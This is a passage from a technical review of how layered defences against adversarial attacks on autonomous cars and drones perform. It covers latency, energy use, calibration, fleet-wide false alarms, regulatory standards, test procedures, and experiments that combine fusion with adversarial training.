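Residual tests, motion checks such as Han and colleagues' VisionGuard, and comparisons between sensors can run in parallel because no other layer has to wait for their output. Purifiers and patch removers have to finish before the object detector can start.

The four-legged robot in *Efficient Autonomous Navigation of a Quadruped Robot in Underground Mines* (2026) typically took 176 milliseconds to turn a LiDAR scan into a movement command. Its localisation sometimes took 1.1 seconds, but this ran separately, so the robot kept responding at its normal speed. A slow attack detector could also run separately, although its alarm would arrive up to a second late.

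Some safety checks can also skip slow stages. *PRISA* (2026) describes a roadside unit that assesses collision risks at junctions. Its Jetson AGX Thor takes 21 milliseconds to detect and track objects in LiDAR data but 143 milliseconds to predict their paths. The unit calculates the time to collision from measured positions and speeds, as an emergency-braking controller does, without waiting for the prediction.

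Running two processors at once doesn't always shorten the delay. *PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch remover that runs on the main processor while the object detector runs on the graphics processor. It divides each image into small areas, finds those with the most unusual pixel statistics and simplifies them. The two processors can work on different images at the same time, but each image still has to pass through the patch remover before it reaches the detector. On a Jetson Orin, this took 0.78 seconds for images 416 pixels wide, during which a car at 25 metres per second would travel almost 20 metres. The researchers consider such times feasible for real-time use, which may be true for a surveillance camera but not for a fast car. They also process images in batches of two to four, so with a camera recording 20 frames a second, the first image in a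 batch of four would wait another 150 milliseconds for the last.

AdROD shows that a selector can save computation. It uses random numbers to generate ten varied versions of an object detector, so that a patch is unlikely to fool them all. Running all ten continuously cut the Jetson AGX Xavier's speed from 67 images a second to 5.4. A second mode, AdROD-II, runs only the original detector until a tracked object suddenly disappears for three frames. It then tries the varied versions one by one until it finds the object again. This mode processed about 69 images a second without an attack and an average of 13.9 during one.

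Wu and colleagues point out that 13.9 images a second meets a common deadline of 100 milliseconds per image. But if AdROD-II tries all ten versions, their formula gives about 196 milliseconds per image, so even with a selector, the car needs a computer that can handle that worst case.

Waiting for the object to disappear can also cause missed stops. In simulated approaches to a stop sign with a patch on it, AdROD-II missed more stops at 40 km/h when the perception software ran only five to ten times a second, while the continuous mode missed none.

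### Energy and weight on a small drone

A drone has to carry the computer that runs its defence. Suppose a 2-kilogram drone needs 300 watts to hover and has a 100 watt-hour battery, enough for 20 minutes. The defence needs an extra computer that weighs 200 grams with its cooling and draws 15 watts. Hovering power grows roughly with weight to the power of 1.5, so 10% more weight requires 15% more power, or 46 watts, about three times what the computer itself draws. The drone now needs 361 watts and can hover for less than 17 minutes.

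Software that fits on the existing computer avoids the extra weight. PID-Piper and SpecGuard could probably run there, since they use about 7% and 15% more processor time. Cleaning images takes much more computation. Chattopadhyay and colleagues estimated that PatchBlock uses 15.8 joules per batch on a laptop, compared with 48.9 for Jedi. If a batch contains two to four images, cleaning ten images a second with PatchBlock would take 40 to 79 watts. An embedded computer might use less energy but would also work more slowly.

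Heat can make a defence slower in flight than on the workbench, because a hot processor slows down to avoid damage. *aerial-autonomy-stack* (2026), a system for simulating and operating drones, therefore includes tests in which the drone's own computer processes simulated camera images. The tests check whether the models fit in the computer's graphics memory and stay fast enough as it heats up.

### Extra sensors and their calibration

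Each additional sensor adds weight and produces more data to process. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues warn that fusion and certified defences often need too much computation for real-time use. BEVFusion, a model that combines cameras with LiDAR, takes 119 milliseconds per scene on a powerful desktop graphics card, according to *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025). A vehicle moving at 25 metres per second travels about three metres in that time.

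Engineers also have to keep the sensors aligned in space and time. If a knock turns the LiDAR by half a degree, an object 50 metres away appears 44 centimetres to one side, about the width of a pedestrian. If the camera image is 50 milliseconds older than the LiDAR scan, an object approaching at 25 metres per second appears 1.25 metres farther away in the image. A check that compares the two sensors might report an attack in either case, unless designers raise its threshold.

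Software can make cheaper sensors more useful. Savva and colleagues describe a small network that adds detail to scans from low-resolution LiDAR and removes stray points. It processes 400 scans a second and reduced position errors by up to 58% on data from a 15-minute drive. But the added points are estimates based on the same laser returns, so they aren't independent evidence that an object exists.

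### Lost clean performance

Wu and colleagues measured how several defences affect an object detector on ordinary photographs. Average precision here runs from 0 to 1, and the times are multiples of the undefended object detector's:

| Defence | Time per image | Average precision, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.562 |
| Adversarial training with patches on stop signs | 1 | 0.539 |
| Smoothing areas of sharp contrast | 1.1 | 0.472 |
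| Segment and Complete | 5.6 | 0.558 |
| JPEG compression | 6.7 | 0.537 |
| AdROD, continuous mode | 13.1 | 0.541 |
| ObjectSeeker (repeated detection with parts of the image masked) | 96.6 | 0.557 |

Smoothing is fast but lowers average precision by 0.09, while Segment and Complete lowers it by almost nothing but takes much longer. Adversarial training reduces precision slightly. Such losses affect the car on every trip, even though it may never meet an attacker.

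Combining layers can also reduce precision by more than the sum of their separate losses. AdROD varies the object detector's weights and shuffles small groups of pixels in the image. Varying the weights alone reduced precision by 0.018, and shuffling alone by 0.086. Together they reduced it by 0.138, although they also stopped far more attacks than either did alone. AdROD recovered most of this loss by selecting detections more carefully and merging them with those from the original object detector, but this took more computing time. Designers therefore need to measure clean performance with all layers switched on.

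### Gecko and the cost of isolating an input

Li, Wang and Zhang, in *Software Availability Protection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, measured what it costs to cut off a compromised input while a vehicle keeps moving. Their system, Gecko, published in 2025, deals with attackers who exploit a programming error to overwrite the vehicle's memory. It works as follows:

1. Before use, Gecko divides the control software into compartments that can't freely change one another's data. It saves a copy of the memory right after the software starts.
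2. During operation, it checks for forbidden changes to important values and forbidden jumps in the program.
3. When it finds one, it traces the data back to the compartment that received the malicious input and replaces that compartment with a simpler one.
4. It restores the saved memory, and the software continues.

The researchers tested Gecko on the ArduPilot drone software and a Jackal ground robot, both in simulated environments:

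| Measure | ArduPilot drone | Jackal robot |
|---|---|---|
| Extra running time, no attack | 8.28% | 7.52% |
| Extra memory | 10.85 MB | 184 MB |
| Average recovery time | 15.1 ms | 35.4 ms |
| Tasks that met their deadlines during recovery | 35 of 39 (89.7%) | 5 of 6 (83.3%) |

The paper's summary combines the drone's overhead with the robot's deadline result, so its two main figures come from different machines. Without an attack, no task missed a deadline. During recovery, some tasks missed a deadline, but none missed more than one.

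These results compare well with restarting. The robot needed 3.56 seconds to restart its program and 87 seconds to restart completely, but a delay of more than 0.2 seconds could take it over 0.4 metres off its path. Even so, 15.1 milliseconds is about 12 cycles of a drone controller that runs 800 times a second.

The replacement compartment can be harder to build than the isolation. For an input such as an operator's command, the replacement can return a default value. But when the researchers disabled the drone's IMU, a default value kept the drone flying only briefly before it returned to its landing point. They then replayed sensor data recorded on an earlier flight, and the drone completed its mission with an average deviation of 0.12 metres. Replayed data would be unreliable in a real flight with different wind.

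Gecko doesn't cover sensor attacks. A false GPS position, for example, enters the software as valid data and breaks no memory rule, so Gecko would not react to it. Gecko's results show that isolation and recovery can be fast enough for a vehicle once something else has identified the bad input.

### Unnecessary stops

Stopping in response to an alarm can cause a collision. Suppose a taxi on a motorway brakes as hard as it can with another car 25 metres behind it, both travelling at 25 metres per second. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, that car travels 37.5 metres before it starts braking, so it hits the taxi even if it then brakes just as hard. If the taxi slows at only 2 metres per second squared, the gap shrinks by just over two metres in those 1.5 seconds, which leaves the other driver time to respond.

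Stopping many cars at once can also block traffic. On 20 December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across San Francisco. It was not an attack; Fortune (2025) reported that a substation fire caused it and that 130,000 homes and businesses lost power. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of junctions, and other cars had to swerve around them. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reports that Waymo, which had about 1,000 taxis in the city, suspended its service that evening and that tow-truck operators spent hours removing cars.

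In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo blamed the citywide gridlock mainly on the scale of the power cut and the number of dark traffic lights. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society quotes Waymo's explanation that its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights, but so many requested confirmation at once that some had to wait. The commentary adds that some taxis were blocking one another.

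Attack alarms could overwhelm the remote workers who respond to them. Suppose the workers can answer 40 requests a minute and a fleet normally sends eight. If GPS interference across a district raises this to 100, the backlog grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach a worker. An attacker might be able to cause this with a jammer. Designers therefore need to test what happens when the whole fleet raises an alarm, and cars need a way to leave the traffic lane without help.

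Cars were stranded again in 2026, also without an attack. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) describes dozens of Waymo cars stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, some of which ran out of power and needed towing. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the city's mayor then asked California for stricter rules on driverless cars during major events and emergencies. Unnecessary stops can therefore also reduce public support for a company.

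### Retraining and retuning

Developers regularly retrain perception models on new data, and each new version can disrupt the other defences. Suppose a detector compares the camera's distance estimates with the radar's and raises an alarm when they differ by more than 3 metres. If the differences on normal inputs follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, the detector wrongly flags 0.27% of those inputs. A retrained model might find more pedestrians but estimate distances slightly less precisely, raising the standard deviation of the differences to 1.2 metres. The false alarm rate would then more than quadruple, to 1.24%.

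The detection threshold also needs retuning when accuracy improves. If the standard deviation falls to 0.8 metres, false alarms almost disappear, but an attacker can still falsify the distance by nearly 3 metres without being detected. Lowering the threshold to 2.4 metres would reduce that margin and keep the original false alarm rate.

Other layers may also need retraining. AdROD's generator produces changes to one particular object detector, so developers would have to retrain the generator for a new detector, which takes about 10 hours on one graphics card. They would also have to check the confidence threshold, which Wu and colleagues chose by examining the old detector's errors. A recovery policy like SpecGuard's has learned to handle the errors that remain after state reconstruction, and may do worse if those errors change. It makes sense to retune the layers in the order data passes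 through them, because changing the purifier alters the input to every later layer.

### What developers have to show again

Four documents cover much of this work for road vehicles. The three from ISO, the international standards organisation, are voluntary unless a contract or law requires them. UN Regulation 155 is binding in countries that apply it.

| Document | Subject | What to review after retraining a model |
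|---|---|---|
| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life | Whether the threat analysis, the remaining risks and the evidence for the defences still hold |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards from a system that works as designed but not well enough | Whether missed objects and needless braking remain acceptably rare, including in unfamiliar situations |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety of AI in road vehicles | Whether the training data, test results and safety argument still support the new model |
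| UN Regulation 155 (in force since 2021) | Official approval of a vehicle type's cybersecurity | Whether the change affects cybersecurity or the approved documents; if so, the manufacturer must notify the approval authority |

Once notified of a change, the authority can accept it or require further assessment. Regulation 155 also requires manufacturers to have a certified system for managing cybersecurity and to report on their monitoring of attacks at least once a year. The certificate lasts at most three years.

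None of the four sets a maximum false alarm rate for an attack detector or requires a particular combination of layers, so developers have to choose the limits and justify them. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, but it does cover needless braking that a detector causes when there is no attack. Raising the detector's threshold to reduce needless braking therefore helps the safety argument under ISO 21448 but weakens the one under ISO/SAE 21434. If separate teams handle the two standards, each needs to see the other's test results before it changes the threshold.

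## Testing a combined defence

Testing each layer separately can't show that a combined defence makes a vehicle safer, because other parts of the vehicle can cancel an error that gets past a layer, or make it worse.

### How an error becomes a crash

Zhang and colleagues trace errors through a vehicle with a diagram they call a System Error Propagation Graph. Each node is an attack, an error in one part of the software, or a physical result such as a collision. Each arrow between nodes has a condition that must hold for the error to spread. The nodes also record how precisely the attacker controls the error, how many consecutive frames it affects and how close to the vehicle it appears.

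In their worked example, an attacker uses LiDAR spoofing to create a false vehicle ahead of a car. There are two routes from this attack to hard braking:

- **Through detection alone.** The object detector reports a vehicle directly in front of the car, and the planner brakes. This only works if the false vehicle appears very close, which is where LiDAR spoofing is hardest.
- **Through tracking and prediction.** The attacker creates the false vehicle farther away and moves it over many frames. The tracker follows it, the predictor calculates that it will soon be in the car's way, and the planner brakes hard. Zhang and colleagues consider this achievable with existing spoofing techniques.

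On both routes, the false LiDAR data must also outweigh the camera data during fusion. A test of the LiDAR object detector alone would count a false vehicle as a failure even if the car would not brake for it.

Ordinary driving software can stop a detection error from spreading. Apollo smooths the paths of tracked objects before predicting their movement, and it may make no prediction for an object that is hardly moving. One published attack uses small detection errors to make a parked car seem about to drive off. Zhang and colleagues point out that Apollo would not predict a path for a parked car, so the attack would fail at the prediction stage.

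A brief labelling error can also disrupt prediction. Using recorded data from nuScenes, Zhang and colleagues changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object and discarded the car's history. The new track was too short for a prediction, so the software had no forecast for the car. A test that counts only missed objects would not detect this error.

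Two experts each drew a graph for every attack, then agreed on a joint version. In a pilot study, 15 security researchers each checked the graph of a paper they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each of six aspects, but only 53% approved of how the graphs represent uncertainty. Designers can use such a graph to choose which attacks to test, but not to estimate how often the vehicle will crash, because it contains no probabilities.

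### Rules that cancel a model's error

*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on three complete driving programs, called agents, from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition that uses the CARLA simulator. All three agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, use a neural network to interpret camera images. In TCP and NEAT, the network predicts points along the car's future path, and a PID controller converts these into steering commands. Both also have a rule that steers the car towards the next GPS point on the route if the predicted path points too far away from it.

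The researchers optimised adversarial patches with full access to the networks, but assumed the attacker knew nothing about the controllers and rules. Some patches were meant to stop the car and others to steer it off course.

The stopping patches worked on all three agents. In the tests of TCP, neither a patch of random noise nor a patch optimised without correcting for the simulator's lighting had any effect.

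The steering patches changed the direction that the networks in TCP and NEAT predicted, but the cars stayed in their lanes. When the researchers switched off TCP's GPS rule, the same kind of attack pushed the car out of its lane. NEAT stayed in its lane even without its rule, probably because of its PID controller. Wong and colleagues calculated from the competition's routes that the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

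The GPS rule checks the car's direction, which may be why it didn't prevent needless stops. The rule lets the GPS position overrule the camera, so it could become a weakness if the attacker also controlled GPS. The study covered only two locations in one town and didn't test attacks designed with the rules in mind. The patches also kept a fixed brightness in all lighting, which a printed patch can't do.

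These rules prevented the steering attacks, although nobody added them as a defence against patches. A fair test of a new defence therefore has to keep them in every version of the vehicle. If researchers compare an unprotected network with a complete, protected car, they may credit the defence with stopping attacks that the GPS rule stopped.

### Sign attacks on commercial cars

The same difference between a model and a complete system appears in cars on sale. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models, from best-selling brands in the United States, that recognise traffic signs and display them to the driver. They put adversarial stickers on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs to hide the signs from the cars.

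The researchers chose three published attacks that had worked on unfamiliar models, and developed each one on two publicly available object detectors. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, so there were 30 combinations of attack, object detector, car and sign. They tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph on a rooftop car park in sunshine.

| Attack | Success on unfamiliar models in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the commercial cars |
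|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The attacks' overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The original results also poorly predicted which attack would work. FTE, the most successful attack in the papers, failed every time, while one version of RP2 hid the stop sign from one car in all three runs.

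Wang and colleagues suspect that the cars' memory for signs is a major reason for the low success rate. To test this memory, they showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign stored after 60 seconds and deleted it only after passing its location.

This kind of memory makes it harder to hide a sign but easier to create a false one. Suppose a car has ten independent opportunities to recognise a sign as it approaches. An attack that hides the sign 90% of the time must succeed all ten times, which happens in 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of approaches. A false sign that the car recognises 10% of the time needs to be recognised just once, which happens in 65% of approaches. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results to allow for memory, some attacks with reported success rates of about 50 to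 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

Memory doesn't explain the differences between the cars, though. The only car without memory for signs resisted all six attacks on it, and both successful attacks hid stop signs from a car with memory. Other factors, such as how well each car's model recognises signs, must also matter.

The tests measured whether a sign appeared on the display, not whether a car stopped. The attackers had no access to the cars' software, so the results don't show how the cars would perform against an attack designed for them.

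### A test procedure

The procedure below is for a vehicle with three layers: robust training, sensor fusion, and detection with recovery.

1. **Fix the threat model.** The developers write it down before seeing any results, along with the outcomes that count as failures, so that they can't exclude a successful attack afterwards.
2. **Build all eight versions.** Each of the three layers can be on or off, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 combinations. Switching off robust training means using the same model with conventional training. Switching off fusion could mean using one sensor or using an ordinary fusion rule, so the developers have to specify which.
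3. **Attack each version separately.** The attacker knows which layers are on and how they work.
4. **Measure crashes or failed missions in a closed-loop test.** All versions face the same roads or flight routes, traffic and weather.
5. **Measure clean performance and delay.** The developers run every version without an attack and record needless stops, accuracy, and both the average and the longest delays.
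6. **Repeat the test on hardware.** At a minimum, this covers the version with no layers, the best single layer and the full system. The software runs on the vehicle's own computer, first with simulated sensor data and then on a closed track or flight range with real attack equipment.

With 1,000 one-minute runs per version, step 4 takes about 133 hours of simulated driving for each type of attack. Developers can finish sooner by running several simulations at once.

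Tests on recordings can't replace step 4. Sahu and colleagues distinguish two kinds: tests of a single model, and tests that run the whole driving system and compare its output with what an expert driver did. Neither kind shows whether a late correction would have avoided a crash.

### Making the attacks strong enough

Any defence looks good when it is tested only against weak attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen published defences, even though the developers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. No single method would have defeated all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that researchers have to tailor the attack to each defence and can't automate this work.

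*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends constructing an attack only after completely specifying the defence, so each of the eight versions of the defence needs its own attack. Researchers who reuse an attack designed for the full system may waste effort on evading a detector that the version they are testing doesn't have.

The same paper recommends running several attacks and counting the most successful one for each input. Suppose a patch causes a crash in 30% of test scenes and GPS spoofing causes one in a different 30%. Testing either attack alone gives a crash rate of 30%, but an attacker who can choose between them for each scene can cause crashes in 60%.

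Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, list signs that an attack is too weak. Several of their checks suit a combined defence:

- Giving the attacker more freedom should increase the success rate, and with enough freedom every attack should succeed.
- Doubling the number of search steps should make no difference. If it does, the search stopped too early.
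- Attacks that use the model's gradients should do better than attacks that don't. If they do worse, the defence may only be hiding the gradients.
- The test should include attacks that were absent from training.

Stopping the search for attacks early is a particular problem when comparing versions of the defence. Each added layer makes the search harder, so giving every version the same computing time may favour the full system. The developers should continue each search until more time no longer helps, and try every attack they find on every version. If an attack designed for the full system defeats a single layer that had seemed secure, the search against that layer was too weak.

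Carlini and colleagues allow the defender to keep some information secret if it is easy to replace and the attacker cannot work it out. The defender can therefore hide random numbers that are newly drawn for each image, but not the design of a detector.

### The gain from combining

The gain from combining is the full system's result minus that of the best single layer. If S is the share of attacked runs that end without a crash, the gain is

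$$G = S_{\text{all}} - \max(S_{\text{training}},\ S_{\text{fusion}},\ S_{\text{detection}})$$

The numbers in this table are invented to show the calculation, with 1,000 runs per version:

| Layers switched on | Attacked runs without a crash | Needless hard stops per 1,000 normal runs | Added delay (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 2 | 0 |
| Robust training | 55% | 3 | 0 |
| Fusion | 70% | 2 | 40 |
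| Detection and recovery | 62% | 12 | 5 |
| Robust training and fusion | 78% | 3 | 40 |
| Robust training and detection | 71% | 14 | 5 |
| Fusion and detection | 84% | 13 | 45 |
| All three | 85% | 14 | 45 |

Fusion is the best single layer, so the gain from combining layers is 85 − 70, or 15 percentage points. The full system improves on the undefended vehicle by 45 points, but fusion alone provides 30 of those points.

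The other rows show which layers are worth keeping. Robust training raises the share of safe runs by 15 points when it is the only layer, but by only one point when fusion and detection are already on. With 1,000 runs per version, a one-point difference could easily be due to chance. The developers might decide that such a small gain doesn't justify the expense of retraining the model after every update.

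Compared with fusion alone, the full system prevents 150 crashes in 1,000 attacked runs but causes 12 more needless hard stops in 1,000 normal ones. If the developers consider a crash 100 times as bad as a needless stop, the full system is better only if more than about one run in 1,250 is under attack. An attack rate that high is unlikely for most taxis, so the developers would first need to reduce the false alarms. They can look for a better detector threshold by plotting missed attacks against false alarms at many thresholds, as Carlini and colleagues recommend for any defence that rejects inputs.

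### What 100 runs without a crash can show

A test with no crashes doesn't prove that the crash rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of completing n runs without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, use this to find the highest rate that is still compatible with a result of zero. For 95% confidence, they set the chance equal to 5%:

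$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With n = 100, p is 2.95%. A vehicle that crashes in about 3% of attacked runs would complete 100 runs without a crash about one time in 20. Medical researchers use a shortcut called the rule of three, which divides three by the number of trials and here gives 3%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the rule for samples of more than 30.

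To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, developers need almost 3,000 runs without a crash. Such numbers are practical in a simulator but rarely on a track. The formula also puts some of the published results into perspective:

| Result | Highest failure rate still compatible with it |
|---|---|
| A sign attack failed in all 3 runs on a commercial car | 63% chance that the attack works |
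| SpecGuard recovered a real rover in all 20 missions | 14% of missions not recovered |
| Han and colleagues' VisionGuard detected all 30 manipulated signs on a campus road | 9.5% of signs missed |

For the commercial cars, three failed attempts don't show that a particular attack is harmless, but the 28 unsuccessful combinations together are good evidence that these attacks rarely work.

These limits assume that the runs are independent. A simulator that repeats exactly the same scene 100 times provides only one result. Runs on the same road in the same weather are also less informative than runs in varied conditions. The calculated rate applies only to attacks like those tested, so it does not cover an attacker who searches for a weakness.

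The number of test runs also affects how precisely the gain from combining defences can be estimated. In the invented example, the 95% range for the 15-point gain is about 11 to 19 points with 1,000 runs per version, but about 4 to 26 points with 100.

### A score based on expert judgement

Running all these tests takes a lot of work, so a simple score for comparing defences would be useful. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues propose one called the Autonomous Systems Adversarial Defense Score, or AS-ADS:

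$$\text{AS-ADS} = \frac{R + A + I + E}{4} \times 5$$

R stands for real-time response, A for adaptability to new attacks, I for interpretability (how easily people can understand the defence's decisions) and E for efficient use of computing resources. Each is scored from 0 to 1. For example, a defence gets 0 for efficiency if it needs a lot of computation and 1 if it is light enough to run on a vehicle's own computer. The result is rounded to the nearest half.

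The survey gives the range as 1 to 5, but the formula produces 0 for a defence that scores zero on everything. The text also allows steps of 0.25, but the scoring guide doesn't describe a score of 0.75.

A more serious limitation is that no part of the score measures how many attacks a defence stops. A program that did nothing would be fast, easy to understand and lightweight. With full points for those qualities and none for adaptability, it would score 3.75 before rounding, while purification with a diffusion model, which stops some attacks, scores 2.

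The researchers assigned the points from each paper's reported findings and their own expert knowledge, without running the defences. The scores therefore can't correct for tests that used only weak attacks. Jedi scores 4, as does Segment and Complete, although adversarial clothing almost completely defeated both in tests by Li and colleagues.

In their survey, Lopez Pellicer and colleagues scored 30 defences and concluded that unified frameworks suit autonomous vehicles best. But the only perfect score went to a pre-processing defence by Jing and colleagues, which masks suspected patches and fills in the gaps from the surrounding image. Another table in the survey lists this defence as unified. The published scores average 3.8 for the eight unified defences and 4.2 for the three certified ones. Three is a small sample, but these averages don't support their conclusion. The scoring also leaves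 out adversarial training and ensembles, so it can't show whether a combined defence is more suitable than those.

The survey warns that a score of 5 doesn't mean a defence is perfect. It recommends that future studies report accuracy, running time and memory use on standard datasets and attacks. AS-ADS could help a developer decide which defences to test first, especially for a small drone that can't run the slower ones.

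### What earlier studies tested

Few published studies come close to the full procedure. Khan and colleagues examined how researchers had evaluated attacks on car perception in 48 papers published from 2019 to 2025:

| Type of evidence | Papers out of 48 |
|---|---|
| Tests in the real world | 15 |
| Attacks on sensor fusion | 7 |
| Attacks that gradually reduce performance | 0 |

Fewer than 15 papers included real-world tests in varied weather and light. Many papers relied on the same few datasets of recorded drives, such as KITTI, which cover a limited range of places and road types. Only a few tested a coordinated attack on several sensors at once, and the 16 papers that proposed fusion as a defence often didn't test it.

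The lack of long-term studies matters because detectors usually look for sudden changes. Suppose an attacker shifts the LiDAR's calibration by a hundredth of a degree each day. After 50 days, the LiDAR is half a degree out of line with the camera. A detector that regularly updates its definition of normal from recent data might never raise an alarm. Khan and colleagues suggest that malware could cause this kind of damage. The driverless taxi's threat model excludes malware, but wear and vibration can also shift a sensor slowly, so a long test would be useful even without an attacker.

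Khan and colleagues attribute the gaps partly to the cost and expertise that testing requires. Researchers who attack two sensors together have to synchronise different kinds of equipment and understand signal processing, machine learning and vehicle engineering. Road tests also require a closed track, safety drivers and an expensive car.

According to Khan and colleagues, common simulators such as CARLA and Apollo's have no built-in support for LiDAR spoofing or for attacks that aim an infrared laser at a camera. A realistic simulation of LiDAR spoofing has to include pulse timing, beam spread and the way the sensor processes what it receives. For an infrared laser attack, it has to include the weather and the point at which the camera's sensor saturates. Researchers often insert the false data directly instead, which tests the software but not whether an attacker could produce that data.

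Manufacturers could run more complete tests because they know how their cars combine sensor data. Academic researchers rarely have access to the software that does this, so they usually can't switch individual layers of defence on and off in a commercial car.

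## Experiments that compare combined and single defences

Most published experiments combine only two of the three main defences: robust training, sensor fusion and detection. Some combinations worked far better than each defence alone, but others made the perception system easier to fool.

### Adversarial training on one sensor of a fused model

Fusion and adversarial training each help against some attacks, but Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, found that an adversarially trained fusion model was often worse than fusion alone.

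The experiment compared four versions of the object detector YOLOv4. One used only camera images, and another used only LiDAR data converted into an image of distances. The early-fusion version added the distance image to the camera image as extra channels. The late-fusion version extracted features from each sensor separately before merging them, which other papers would call mid-level fusion. The attacker had full knowledge of each model and altered the data from one sensor at a time, either everywhere or only inside the boxes around cars. Attacks inside the boxes are closer to what a patch or an object on a car could do.

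Before any adversarial training, the models that fused camera and LiDAR data detected objects more accurately than those using either sensor alone. On 202 test images from Waymo's public recordings, average precision (from 0 to 1, averaged over cars, pedestrians and cyclists) was 0.361 for early fusion, 0.350 for late fusion, 0.322 for the camera alone and 0.238 for LiDAR alone. The fused models also usually resisted attacks on one sensor better, especially early fusion when the attacker could change the whole image.

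The researchers then trained the models on altered data:

- **Camera only.** Training on changes to whole images reduced early fusion's clean score from 0.361 to 0.200. It also made early fusion less robust to camera attacks, except very strong ones that defeated every model anyway.
- **LiDAR only.** Early fusion became more robust when the attacker could move all the laser points, but less robust when the attacker could move only the points on cars.
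- **Both sensors.** Early fusion gained a little against attacks on the whole image or the whole point cloud. Late fusion still did worse against camera attacks than the original model, and both became more vulnerable to LiDAR attacks confined to cars.

Training a model to resist attacks on one sensor also usually weakened it against attacks on the other. A plausible reason is that a model that learns to rely less on its camera relies more on its LiDAR, so false LiDAR data does more damage.

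Wang and colleagues blame much of the harm on overfitting to an unrealistic attack. A model trained on changes anywhere in the image draws overly conservative boxes, much larger than the cars. These boxes contain the cars, but a planner can't use them to tell where the free road begins. Training on changes confined to cars did less harm, and joint training on these changes nearly always beat joint training on changes to the whole input, even against attacks on the whole input.

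The loss of clean performance depended on the dataset. Wang and colleagues describe their results on a second dataset, KITTI, as highly consistent with those on the first, but on KITTI camera training reduced early fusion's clean score only from 0.478 to 0.411. The camera-only model lost more, falling from 0.441 to 0.346. The drop to 0.200 is therefore not typical of fused models.

### Training against an object that both sensors detect

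In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) got much better results with a different kind of attack. They designed the shape and texture of an object on a vehicle's roof and simulated how it would appear to both the camera and the LiDAR. The same object had to work on every vehicle in every scene. An attack succeeded if it hid a vehicle the model had previously detected or created at least one false object.

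The researchers tested MMF, a model that fuses camera and LiDAR features, on recordings of 77,818 vehicles in North American cities. They first measured the effect of fusion without any other defence:

| Model | Sensor data the object was designed to corrupt | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR alone | LiDAR | 32.6% |
| Fused | None (random shape and texture) | 9.2% |
| Fused | LiDAR | 15.3% |
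| Fused | Camera | 49.6% |
| Fused | Both | 49.8% |

Adding the camera halved the success rate of the LiDAR attack, but the camera was itself a better target for the attacker. Fusion alone therefore brought no overall gain on either dataset. On KITTI, for example, the best attack succeeded about as often against the fused model (34.7%) as against the LiDAR-only model (33.2%).

The researchers then trained the fused model on the rooftop object, updating the object five times for each model update. They also tried feature denoising, which adds blocks to the camera network to average each feature with similar ones elsewhere in the image.

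| Defence of the fused model | Vehicles hidden | Successful attacks of either kind | Average precision, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2% | 49.8% | 84.6 |
| JPEG compression of the image | 43.2% | 49.6% | 84.5 |
| Adversarial training | 7.8% | 15.0% | About 84.1 |
| Adversarial training and feature denoising | 3.6% | 10.8% | 84.0 |

Training and denoising together prevented 92% of the disappearances with almost no loss of clean performance. They were much less effective against false objects, which still appeared in 7.5% of attacks, down from 11.8%.

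Tu and colleagues attribute the remaining false objects to the way the model matches pixels with laser points. Two objects at very different distances can be only a few pixels apart in the image. If the match is slightly off, the model assigns features from the rooftop object to laser points far behind it and detects a vehicle there. Small mismatches are common because a camera records its image in an instant while a LiDAR takes time to sweep. Adversarial training changes the model's weights but not this matching step, so fixing the problem would require a better fusion method.

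Tu and colleagues did not adversarially train the LiDAR-only model, so their experiment doesn't show whether the combination beats its best single part. They also trained and tested on the same type of attack, and warn that the protection may not extend to other types. They don't say in their main text whether they designed a new object against each hardened model, as an adaptive attacker would.

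### Why the two studies disagree

The studies trained and tested on very different attacks. Wang and colleagues mostly trained on faint changes to one sensor's data, which no roadside attacker could produce. Tu and colleagues trained on an object that affected both sensors consistently. Wang and colleagues got better results from joint training and from changes confined to cars, which suggests that the choice of training attack affects how well the defence works.

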